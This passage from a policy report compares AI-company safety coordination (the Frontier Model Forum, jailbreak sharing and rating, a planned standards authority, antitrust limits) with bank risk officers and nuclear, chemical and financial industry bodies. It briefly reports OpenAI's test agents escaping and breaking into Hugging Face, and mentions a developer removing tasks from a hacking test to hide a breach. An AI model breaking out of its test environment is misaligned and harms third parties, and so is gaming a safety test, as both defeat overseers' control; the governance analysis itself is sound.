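Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They studied the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those with a chief risk officer held more of the riskiest derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a currency). The increase was in swaps, credit derivatives and options traded privately between banks. Holdings of older, safer types, such as futures, did not increase, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell works.

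They propose two explanations. The first is that risk managers had lost influence during the 1990s boom, when nobody was very worried about a crash, so they began to promote themselves as people who could increase profits for a given amount of risk. Complex derivatives suited that aim. Pernell told Newswise that the officers saw these derivatives as tools for raising risk to the limit of what was allowed.

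The other explanation is "organizational licensing", meaning that the managers of a bank's trading desks felt less need to police themselves once the bank had put an expert in charge of risk. Critics of the three lines model have a similar worry about making several departments responsible for the same danger.

Both explanations are plausible, but so is reverse causation. A bank that planned to expand its trading in complex derivatives would have had good reason to appoint a risk officer first. The University of Toronto gives the example of JP Morgan, which promoted a chief risk officer in 2002 and whose credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold from then to 2008. The whole credit derivatives market was also growing very fast, so the example is weak evidence on its own.

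Other studies have not found this pattern. Ellul and Yerramilli found no significant link between the strength of a bank's risk management before the crisis and its derivatives trading during the crisis. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant rise in derivatives trading at banks that had to appoint a risk officer under the new rules. Neither study looked separately at the riskiest types of derivatives, so they don't refute Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, but they make a general effect less likely.

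Canadian banks are also difficult to explain, because many appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell suggests that the Canadian officers may have had different professional aims, or that chief executives and large investors may have controlled them better. If so, the job's instructions and incentives matter more than its title.

An established risk department can also fail. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out that JPMorgan had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee in 2012 when its London investment office lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy.

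### Officers appointed because the law required it

The rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act created conditions closer to an experiment, because some banks had to appoint a risk officer whatever their attitude to risk. Balasubramanyan and colleagues studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015, comparing how risk changed at banks that had to add an officer or a committee with how it changed at banks that already had one. Any change that affected both groups equally, such as the end of the crisis, would cancel out.

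One study compared 14 banks that had to add a risk committee with 38 that already had one. Share prices became steadier in both groups after the law passed, and the new committees made no significant difference. New risk officers appeared to raise share price volatility by 23%, relative to a typical bank.

That last figure is not good evidence that risk officers are harmful. Only four banks had to appoint one, and they were compared with 19 others. Volatility had jumped more at those 19 banks during the crisis, so it had further to fall afterwards, which made the four look worse. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the apparent effect disappeared. With only four banks, the study could also easily have missed a moderate benefit.

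They also tried comparing banks just above and just below the size thresholds. They again found no effect for committees, but the comparison didn't work for officers because only three usable banks were near the $50 billion threshold.

| Study | Banks and period | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 banks, 1995–2010 | Stronger and weaker risk management | 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk for each standard deviation of the index |
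| Aebi and colleagues | 85 banks, July 2007 to December 2008 | Officers reporting to the board or to the chief executive | Returns 24 points higher with the board, 28 points lower with the chief executive |
| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | 157 banks, 1995–2010 | Banks with and without a risk officer | More of the riskiest derivatives with an officer |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94 banks, 2005–2015; 23 in the test of officers | Officers and committees required by law | No reliable change in risk |

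These results may differ because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much authority and pay the officer had, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured only whether a bank had someone with "risk" in their title. A bank that appoints an officer to satisfy the law can give that person a small budget and ignore their advice. The banks that the law forced to appoint a risk officer had already decided they didn't need one, so they may have had the least to gain or the least intention of listening.

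A risk officer with real standing probably helps somewhat at a bank whose board wants to hear bad news, while the title alone probably does very little. There is some evidence that it matters whom the officer reports to, but it is not conclusive. The licensing effect is a reasonable worry but unproven. A bank's existing attitude to risk probably explains a good part of every favourable result.

### The vacancy at Silicon Valley Bank

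Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after going about eight months of the previous year without a chief risk officer. Laura Izurieta stepped down on April 29, 2022, and took a non-executive role that included helping to find her successor, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). Insurance Journal (2023) reported that she left the bank in October and that Kim Olson took over in December. The bank had $212 billion in assets, far above the size at which US rules require a risk officer.

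The bank made the main mistake behind its failure before the risk officer's post became vacant. Its deposits grew very quickly in 2020 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of the deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money as soon as they heard about the losses.

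The bank's own systems had detected the danger. The Federal Reserve's (2023) review of the failure found that the bank had exceeded its internal limits on interest-rate risk, on and off, since 2017. In April 2022, the month Izurieta stepped down, the bank changed its assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in place. This made the risk look smaller in its reports, although it still held the same bonds and owed the same deposits. The bank also failed its own tests of whether it could find enough cash in an emergency.

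A risk officer with access to the board might have challenged the new assumption or pressed the bank to protect itself against further rate rises. The vacancy probably made that argument easier to avoid. But the bank had exceeded its limits for years while it had a risk officer, and nobody had made it fix the problem.

The Federal Reserve first blamed Silicon Valley Bank's directors and managers for failing to manage its risks. It also blamed the loosening of rules for mid-sized banks after 2018 and its own supervisors, who underestimated the bank's weaknesses and did too little about those they found. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* accepts the criticism of managers and supervisors but puts more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rate rises than on the looser rules. Rising rates explain why the bank failed when it did,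 but they affected every American bank, and most survived.

### What carries over to AI companies

The bank studies would be hard to repeat for AI developers. Economists can use share prices to measure a bank's risk because shareholders bear many of the losses. The worst harm from an AI model would fall mostly on outsiders, so the developer's share price might not reflect that risk. There are also too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison, even with a perfect measure of risk.

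Banks have other protections. Capital rules require them to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses when risk management fails. AI developers have no similar cushion against harm to the public. Large banks also have government supervisors who read their internal reports and can order changes, so a risk officer who loses an argument with the chief executive may find that supervisors raise the same problem a few months later. A risk officer at an AI company would usually have less outside help. This makes the job more important there, but an effect measured at banks could overstate or understate the effect at an AI company.

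The findings about people's behaviour probably apply to AI developers better than the percentages do. Licensing could affect research teams as easily as trading desks. A developer might hire a risk officer mainly to get models through its safety rules as quickly as possible, and that officer would have good reason to bring each model right up to the limit. Removing awkward tasks from a hacking test, as in the earlier release example, would hide a breach much as Silicon Valley Bank's new assumption about deposits did.

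Some banks have also faced risks that they could not measure well. Anette Mikes of Harvard Business School found that some risk departments concentrate on measurement, while others are sceptical of numbers and give top managers alternative scenarios and expert opinions about emerging dangers, which she calls "risk envisionment". The second approach is a better model for AI, where no one has decades of losses to analyse. But a chief executive can dismiss a scenario more easily than a breached limit, so an officer who works this way needs direct access to the board even more.

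## What forums of AI companies have done

A risk officer who suspects a new danger can ask competitors whether they have seen it too, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. Members have exchanged warnings there, but nearly everything outsiders know about the results comes from the Forum itself.

### The Frontier Model Forum

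Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, according to the news items on its *Publications* page. The membership was the same in June 2026, when the Forum's executive director testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) lists the Forum's main achievements as a channel for sharing information about threats, more than $10 million in research funding, and new risk management practices.

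To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a track record on safety, and intends to contribute. The Forum has the tax status of a trade association and a policy against lobbying. Each voting member appoints one director, according to a copy of the Forum's first tax return on the website Siviq.

Most of these directors work in policy. The Frontier Model Forum's latest annual report lists Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy as directors. Only Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, has a title that resembles a risk officer's. Security and biosafety specialists take part in the forum's working groups.

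The Forum started small, hiring Meserole in October 2023 and its next employee in March 2024. In the year to June 2024 it collected $2 million in dues and spent about half of that, including roughly $200,000 on lawyers. Revenue rose to $3 million the following year, about five times the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness.

The four founding companies and several philanthropists paid for a separate $12 million fund for research grants. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that tests whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Company safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test, so it is one of the Forum's easiest results for outsiders to check.

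By the end of July 2026, the Forum had also published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on subjects such as how to test models for dangerous abilities and how to arrange outside assessments. A May 2025 brief described an emerging consensus among companies on when a model's biological abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards.

### What members may tell each other

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on sharing information. The Forum had spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

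Suppose a researcher at one member company finds a series of prompts that makes the flaw-finding model from the earlier examples ignore its safeguards, and suspects that the same prompts would work on rival models. The exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The company checks that the finding belongs to one of three categories. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, including ways to corrupt its training data. Threats are attempts to break into models or tamper with them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon.
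2. The company decides whether to share the finding. The agreement is voluntary, so it can choose to keep quiet.
3. The finding goes through a private channel to the other members, where it is meant to reach the teams working on that risk.
4. The recipients may use it only for safety and security. They could add the prompts to their own tests or train a filter to block them, but they could not use them in a sales pitch about the rival's weak safeguards.
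5. Each recipient decides what to do about it.

A May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses. They are detecting threats, developing models more safely, planning for incidents, testing models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety guidance, monitoring for misuse, and fixing weaknesses in a company's own systems.

The limits on use are the main constraint on a recipient. In its public accounts, the Forum mentions no deadline for fixing a reported weakness and no penalty for a member that takes information without contributing any. The agreement may well be legally binding between the companies, but outsiders can't tell what would happen after a breach.

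The channel is also more for preparing for an emergency than for managing one, because it reaches only member companies. In early 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with non-member frontier developers, and it was still exploring what to share with governments.

### Signs of an effect

Some warnings have passed between companies. Before the agreement, the Forum briefed researchers at other firms on Anthropic's published jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and OpenAI's reports about malicious users. The benefit was probably modest, because the briefings drew on published work that an attentive security team could have found itself.

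Members have since shared more sensitive material. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Three months later the Forum reported that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms.

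This is easy to believe, since a jailbreak for one model often works on others and passing it on takes little effort. But neither account includes a specific case or the number of warnings, so it's unclear whether there were a few useful warnings or hundreds. Without helping attackers, the Forum could publish the number of warnings, how many members contributed, and how long recipients typically took to fix a problem.

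A more visible product is a shared scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic drafted one with outside partners and published an early version when it put its Fable 5 model back on the market in summer 2026. The Frontier Model Forum later released its own, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The Forum's scale combines four scores: how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover.

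If companies adopt the scale, a security team could tell at once whether a rival's warning is urgent. The announcement quoted representatives of five of the six members praising the scale, but no one from Meta. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and the praise doesn't show that any company has changed the order in which it fixes problems.

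The Forum seems to have done less well at informing people outside the industry. Meserole took the job partly to build channels for companies to tell the public and policymakers about new capabilities. In June 2026 he told Congress that the hacking abilities of the latest models had followed a predictable trend, but that policymakers' awareness of it had been "relatively low". He gave this as a reason to strengthen the existing channels. It also suggests that nearly three years of publications had not reached many of their intended readers.

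### After the Hugging Face break-in

A safety forum might be most useful for events like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own. It had already gone to law enforcement when OpenAI connected the activity to its internal tests several days later.

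Hugging Face is not a member of the Forum, so it could not have received a warning through the private channel. The channel could still have helped other developers running similar tests, because they would have wanted to know quickly how the agents had escaped. OpenAI could have told the other members about the agents' behaviour under the agreement, because the behaviour fits the category of capabilities of concern, which includes hacking and acting autonomously.

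It is not publicly known whether the Forum passed on a warning about the break-in. Its list of publications up to July 31 doesn't mention the break-in, but that was only weeks after the event, and a confidential warning wouldn't appear there anyway.

The public response instead included a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published on July 28, and a new standards body, which three of the Forum's members were planning by September.

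### Statements, programmes and standing bodies

"Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself. The statement showed agreement across rival companies but didn't set up a body to act on that agreement.

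The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 2026, is also a statement. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. The promise of alerts could become useful if the signatories agree who must alert whom, and how soon.

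The European Commission's AI Office chairs a standing taskforce where companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI discuss how to apply it. Only signatories can join, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. Because a regulator chairs the taskforce, companies cannot set the agenda alone, but they may also be less willing to describe their own mistakes.

Project Glasswing is run by one company, Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model because of the model's hacking ability and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. One company can start such a scheme quickly because it doesn't need its rivals' consent, and defenders get a working tool instead of a document. But the company chooses the participants and can end the scheme. The draft jailbreak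 scale came out of Anthropic's work with its Glasswing partners, so a single company's programme can supply ideas to a wider forum.

The newest plan is for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the founders hope to open it by early 2027, without government oversight. It would be modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) says it is meant to cover tests before release, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undefined.

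The three companies initially wanted the government involved. A draft White House order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, and the White House told the three to agree on standards among themselves first, according to Li Jia's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. The working group was debating whether the authority should run its own tests or leave testing to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which some members thought had too few resources.

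The group's list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the Commerce Department's testing centre. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Christiano's expertise would be valuable, but he would be advising on standards for a company he helps oversee.

| Venue | Type | Who takes part | What it commits them to |
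|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Standing forum | Six companies | Limits on how they use shared information; sharing itself is voluntary |
| EU signatory taskforce | Standing forum with a regulator in the chair | Companies that signed the EU code | Discussing how to apply the code |
| Pacing the Frontier | Statement | More than 1,200 employees | Nothing; it asks for government help |
| Paris Call | Statement | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts, with no deadlines |
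| Project Glasswing | One company's programme | Anthropic and organisations it selects | Anthropic's conditions for access |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned standing body | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic so far | Undecided |

### What antitrust law allows

Competitors who meet to talk about safety also have to avoid breaking antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can still delay a model by itself, as Anthropic did in November when it postponed its next training run, but two competitors who agree to delay risk violating the act.

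Sharing a jailbreak carries a fairly low antitrust risk, because each company still decides for itself what to build, what to charge and when to launch, and customers get better-protected products. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

An agreement to delay releases is much riskier because it restricts supply. Customers wait longer for a better product, and no participant has to worry about losing them to the others. The effect resembles that of a production quota, even if all the participants want to prevent a disaster.

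Good motives are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court would not accept that competition itself was the problem. An AI company that argued in general terms that racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument. It could try to distinguish its case by showing that a particular model was dangerous and that the delay in releasing it lasted only as long as the repairs.

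Warnings about capabilities fall between these cases. A developer that tells rivals its unreleased model can break into hospital networks also reveals roughly how good its next product will be. The Forum's limits on the use of shared information address this problem, but people cannot forget what they have heard. A careful risk officer would describe the danger and how to test for it, leave out the launch date, and keep product managers off the call.

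In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, under the Sherman Act over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They based the complaint on the companies' public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that his company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs allege that the agreement harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

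Companies that reach the same conclusion separately have not made an agreement, so public statements alone seem like weak evidence of one. But even a weak lawsuit could make company lawyers more cautious about what safety staff may discuss with competitors.

AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes its own structure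 for safety talks to use until the government takes the lead.

Most safety work may not need an antitrust exemption. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes, which vary in protection and oversight, leave companies more room than the debate suggests. One long-standing option is for companies to describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object.

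Official guidance is still patchy. In December 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In June 2026 Meserole asked Congress to clarify what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and when the public can obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

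Clear antitrust guidance would probably be enough to let companies share information about threats, test methods and safeguards. A government rule would be a safer way to coordinate a delay than a private agreement with an exemption. A regulator could require every developer to pass the same test before release, so no company would have to rely on a rival's promise to wait. American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for such a rule, so "Pacing the Frontier" took one of the forms with less legal risk.

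### The critics' case and the members' reply

Critics of these bodies have good reason to worry about who sets the agenda. The Forum's members fund it and appoint its directors. Its work concentrates on serious dangers in biology and cybersecurity, and on how to write and apply safety frameworks. None of its 23 briefs and reports is mainly about who inside a company should have the power to stop a release, a question that could embarrass most of the members.

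The May 2026 brief also gives advice that suits companies with incidents to report. It calls for precise definitions of what they must report and enough time to analyse an incident first, because rushed reports can be unreliable. That concern is reasonable when a report has to explain the cause of a failure, but it does little to justify delaying a first warning, which companies could send within a day and follow with the analysis.

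Another weakness is that some companies do not take part. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are outside the Forum, so a warning shared among members does not protect their models. Meta belongs to the Forum but opposes the new authority, and Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against it, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). The authority is not expected to assess Meta or many developers of open models in its first round, though they could face its standards later if their models become capable enough. Li also reports a fear that the authority could exclude some competitors, especially developers of open models, from setting the standards. The authority could therefore burden other companies while being too weak to restrain its founders.

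Sharing is also voluntary, and members face no penalty for withholding information. A member could learn from the jailbreaks others report while hiding its own most embarrassing ones, and the others might never find out. The standby-capacity example had a similar problem, since a company might promise to contribute and then save its money.

The Forum replies that frank exchange depends on trust, and that companies will share less if they expect fines, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It keeps the agreement narrow so that specialists get information they can use. It also says it wants to bring in more companies. Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. He was talking about channels for sharing information, but within months three of the Forum's members were planning a new institution.

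The reply is convincing for jailbreaks and near misses, where a company needs to admit a weakness early. It is much less convincing for promises to test a model before release or keep emergency staff on duty, because other companies need to know whether a member has kept its promises. The Forum could remain a confidential exchange while the new authority checks promises and punishes breaches. The Information reported that someone who worked with the Forum doubted a new organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create one mainly to answer public concern. Rules that let the authority publish a failed audit of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic without that company's consent would be an early sign that it could help.

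## Safety bodies in nuclear power, chemicals and finance

Competitors in other dangerous industries have already had to choose between sharing information confidentially and setting up a body to check that members keep their promises. American nuclear utilities inspect one another through an institute backed by a powerful regulator. Chemical companies relied for more than a decade on written codes and self-reporting. Banks and insurers mainly share information. The nuclear institute probably did the most to raise standards, although its effect is hard to measure. The chemical programme seems not to have cut pollution, but it may have prevented accidents.

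### Inspections by fellow nuclear operators

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year to police safety at their own plants. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the country has belonged to it since, according to INPO's account in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a report by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO has 22 members, a budget of about $110 million a year and about 375 staff, including people on loan from the utilities.

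INPO inspects each plant about every two years. On the largest visits, 18 to 25 specialists examine maintenance, fire protection and how managers lead, and watch the operating crew handle simulated emergencies. The NRC's inspectors check whether a plant obeys the law, while INPO's compare it with the best practice in the industry. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

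After the visit, INPO gives the plant a rating from 1 to 5 and tells the utility's chief executive in private. A 1 means excellent, and a 5 means that the plant's margin of safety is substantially reduced. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) states that no plant had received a 5 for over a decade. INPO keeps its reports from the public because it depends on plant staff speaking frankly about their own mistakes.

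The ratings matter partly because chief executives have to face each other. They meet several times a year, and Claims Journal (2010) reported that they must attend the meeting about plant evaluations, where executives of poorly performing plants have to answer to the others. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

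If embarrassing a utility doesn't work, INPO can go to the utility's board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. By 2007 it had never needed to suspend a utility, but a suspended utility would have had trouble getting insurance. The utilities' collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reads INPO's evaluation reports and takes the results into account in setting premiums, so a bad evaluation can raise a utility's premiums even if it hasn't had an accident.

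Utilities also face a threat from the regulator, the NRC. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". If a utility fails to report a reportable breach of federal rules, INPO must make sure the NRC learns of it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

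Each utility also has a financial stake in other utilities' reactors. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners contribute when the claims from an accident exceed the damaged plant's own insurance. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and says it pushed the industry to found INPO. A public backlash could cost the owners even more. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan stopped an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States.

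### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors have improved greatly since INPO's early years. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had none of these shutdowns. Radiation doses and workplace accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. The NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top performance category for 2025, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

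Peer inspections have not caught every problem. In 2002, more than twenty years after INPO began work, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found serious corrosion in the lid of its reactor vessel. INPO concluded that a weak safety culture had contributed, and made every US plant study the case. Emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows.

Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's trade association, NEI, gives several reasons for the improvement, including the utilities' own culture, a strong regulator and INPO. Even an INPO executive, Jeff Place, told the American Nuclear Society in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the utilities' staff deserve most of the credit. The regulator's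 ratings are only partly independent evidence, since its oversight programme uses operating data that INPO collects.

The utilities also had a commercial reason to improve. Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, so a plant that runs safely usually earns more. INPO could therefore spread good practice quickly, but it would have had more trouble persuading members to adopt precautions that only cost them money.

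### Responsible Care and its missing inspectors

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

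Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. A company could satisfy it by redesigning a chemical process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the form. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

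King and Lenox tested whether members cut their emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms reported to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 to 160 of the firms were members at any one time, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

When adding up emissions, King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, based on the size of spill that triggers an emergency response. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

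Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. In the simplest analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but this second test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Neither analysis showed any sign that membership sped up improvement.

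Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole chemical industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a typical member of Responsible Care could have published good figures every year even if the programme had achieved nothing. Without a comparison to non-members, the programme might have looked like a success.

### Later studies of pollution and accidents

Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so comparing members with non-members has the same weakness as comparing banks with and without risk officers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For instance, local rules that force a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey make joining cheaper for the whole company but don't directly change emissions from its Louisiana plant.

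Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, enough to undo more than three years of the industry's average progress. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version with a somewhat different sample and measure, found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and found increases of 7% to 9% in only some tests. But neither version found that the programme made members cleaner.

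The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. The true effect is therefore quite uncertain, though both methods found a reduction.

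One plausible explanation for the contrast is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and can kill its own workers, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. Members therefore had good reason to use advice on preventing explosions and less reason to spend money on reducing pollution. If so, a voluntary AI forum should do better at helping developers protect their models from theft than at persuading them to delay a profitable release.

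Responsible Care may also have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did more harm to other chemical companies after a major crisis, and less after the industry set up a new institution. This was good for the members, but it could weaken their incentive to watch one another, because they have less to lose from another company's mistakes if the public blames only the company at fault.

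### What outside certification changed

Critics had long asked for independent checks. The association announced them in 2002, launched them in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). The published version of that study (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

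These results give little reason to expect an auditor's certificate to fix a weak programme, but the chemical auditors mostly checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals. They did not require a particular level of emissions. INPO's inspectors watch a crew respond to a simulated emergency and then rate the plant, which makes it much harder to pass on paperwork alone. A certificate for an AI developer would be worth more if the auditors reran some of the developer's safety tests instead of only confirming that it had a testing policy.

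### How banks share warnings

Financial firms exchange warnings through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). It began in 1999, after a presidential directive asked industry and government to share information about threats to critical infrastructure, according to AFCEA, an association for defence communications and security professionals. FS-ISAC now has nearly 7,000 member firms, with users in more than 70 countries, according to GFCE's *FS-ISAC*.

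Suppose a bank discovers that criminals are emailing its staff a new kind of malicious software. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, the bank may send the details to the centre, but it doesn't have to. Software and analysts compare them with earlier reports, then send an alert that omits the bank's name unless it agrees to be identified. Other banks can feed the technical details straight into their own security systems. In a serious incident, the centre can also call members together at short notice.

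The bank decides how far its information may travel by giving it a colour:

- Red information stays with the people the bank has chosen.
- Amber, the default, lets each member tell its own staff and contractors who need to know.
- Green information can also go to trusted partners in government and other industries.
- White information can go to anyone.

Regulators may not use the members' channels, except for specially authorised staff who need the information for purposes such as protecting their own systems. The centre works with government cybersecurity agencies in the United States and Britain, but it shares a member's information only with that member's permission. These limits help ease the fear that admitting a problem will lead to a fine. The rules also ban members from discussing prices and business plans, and a member that does so can lose its membership and forfeit its fees.

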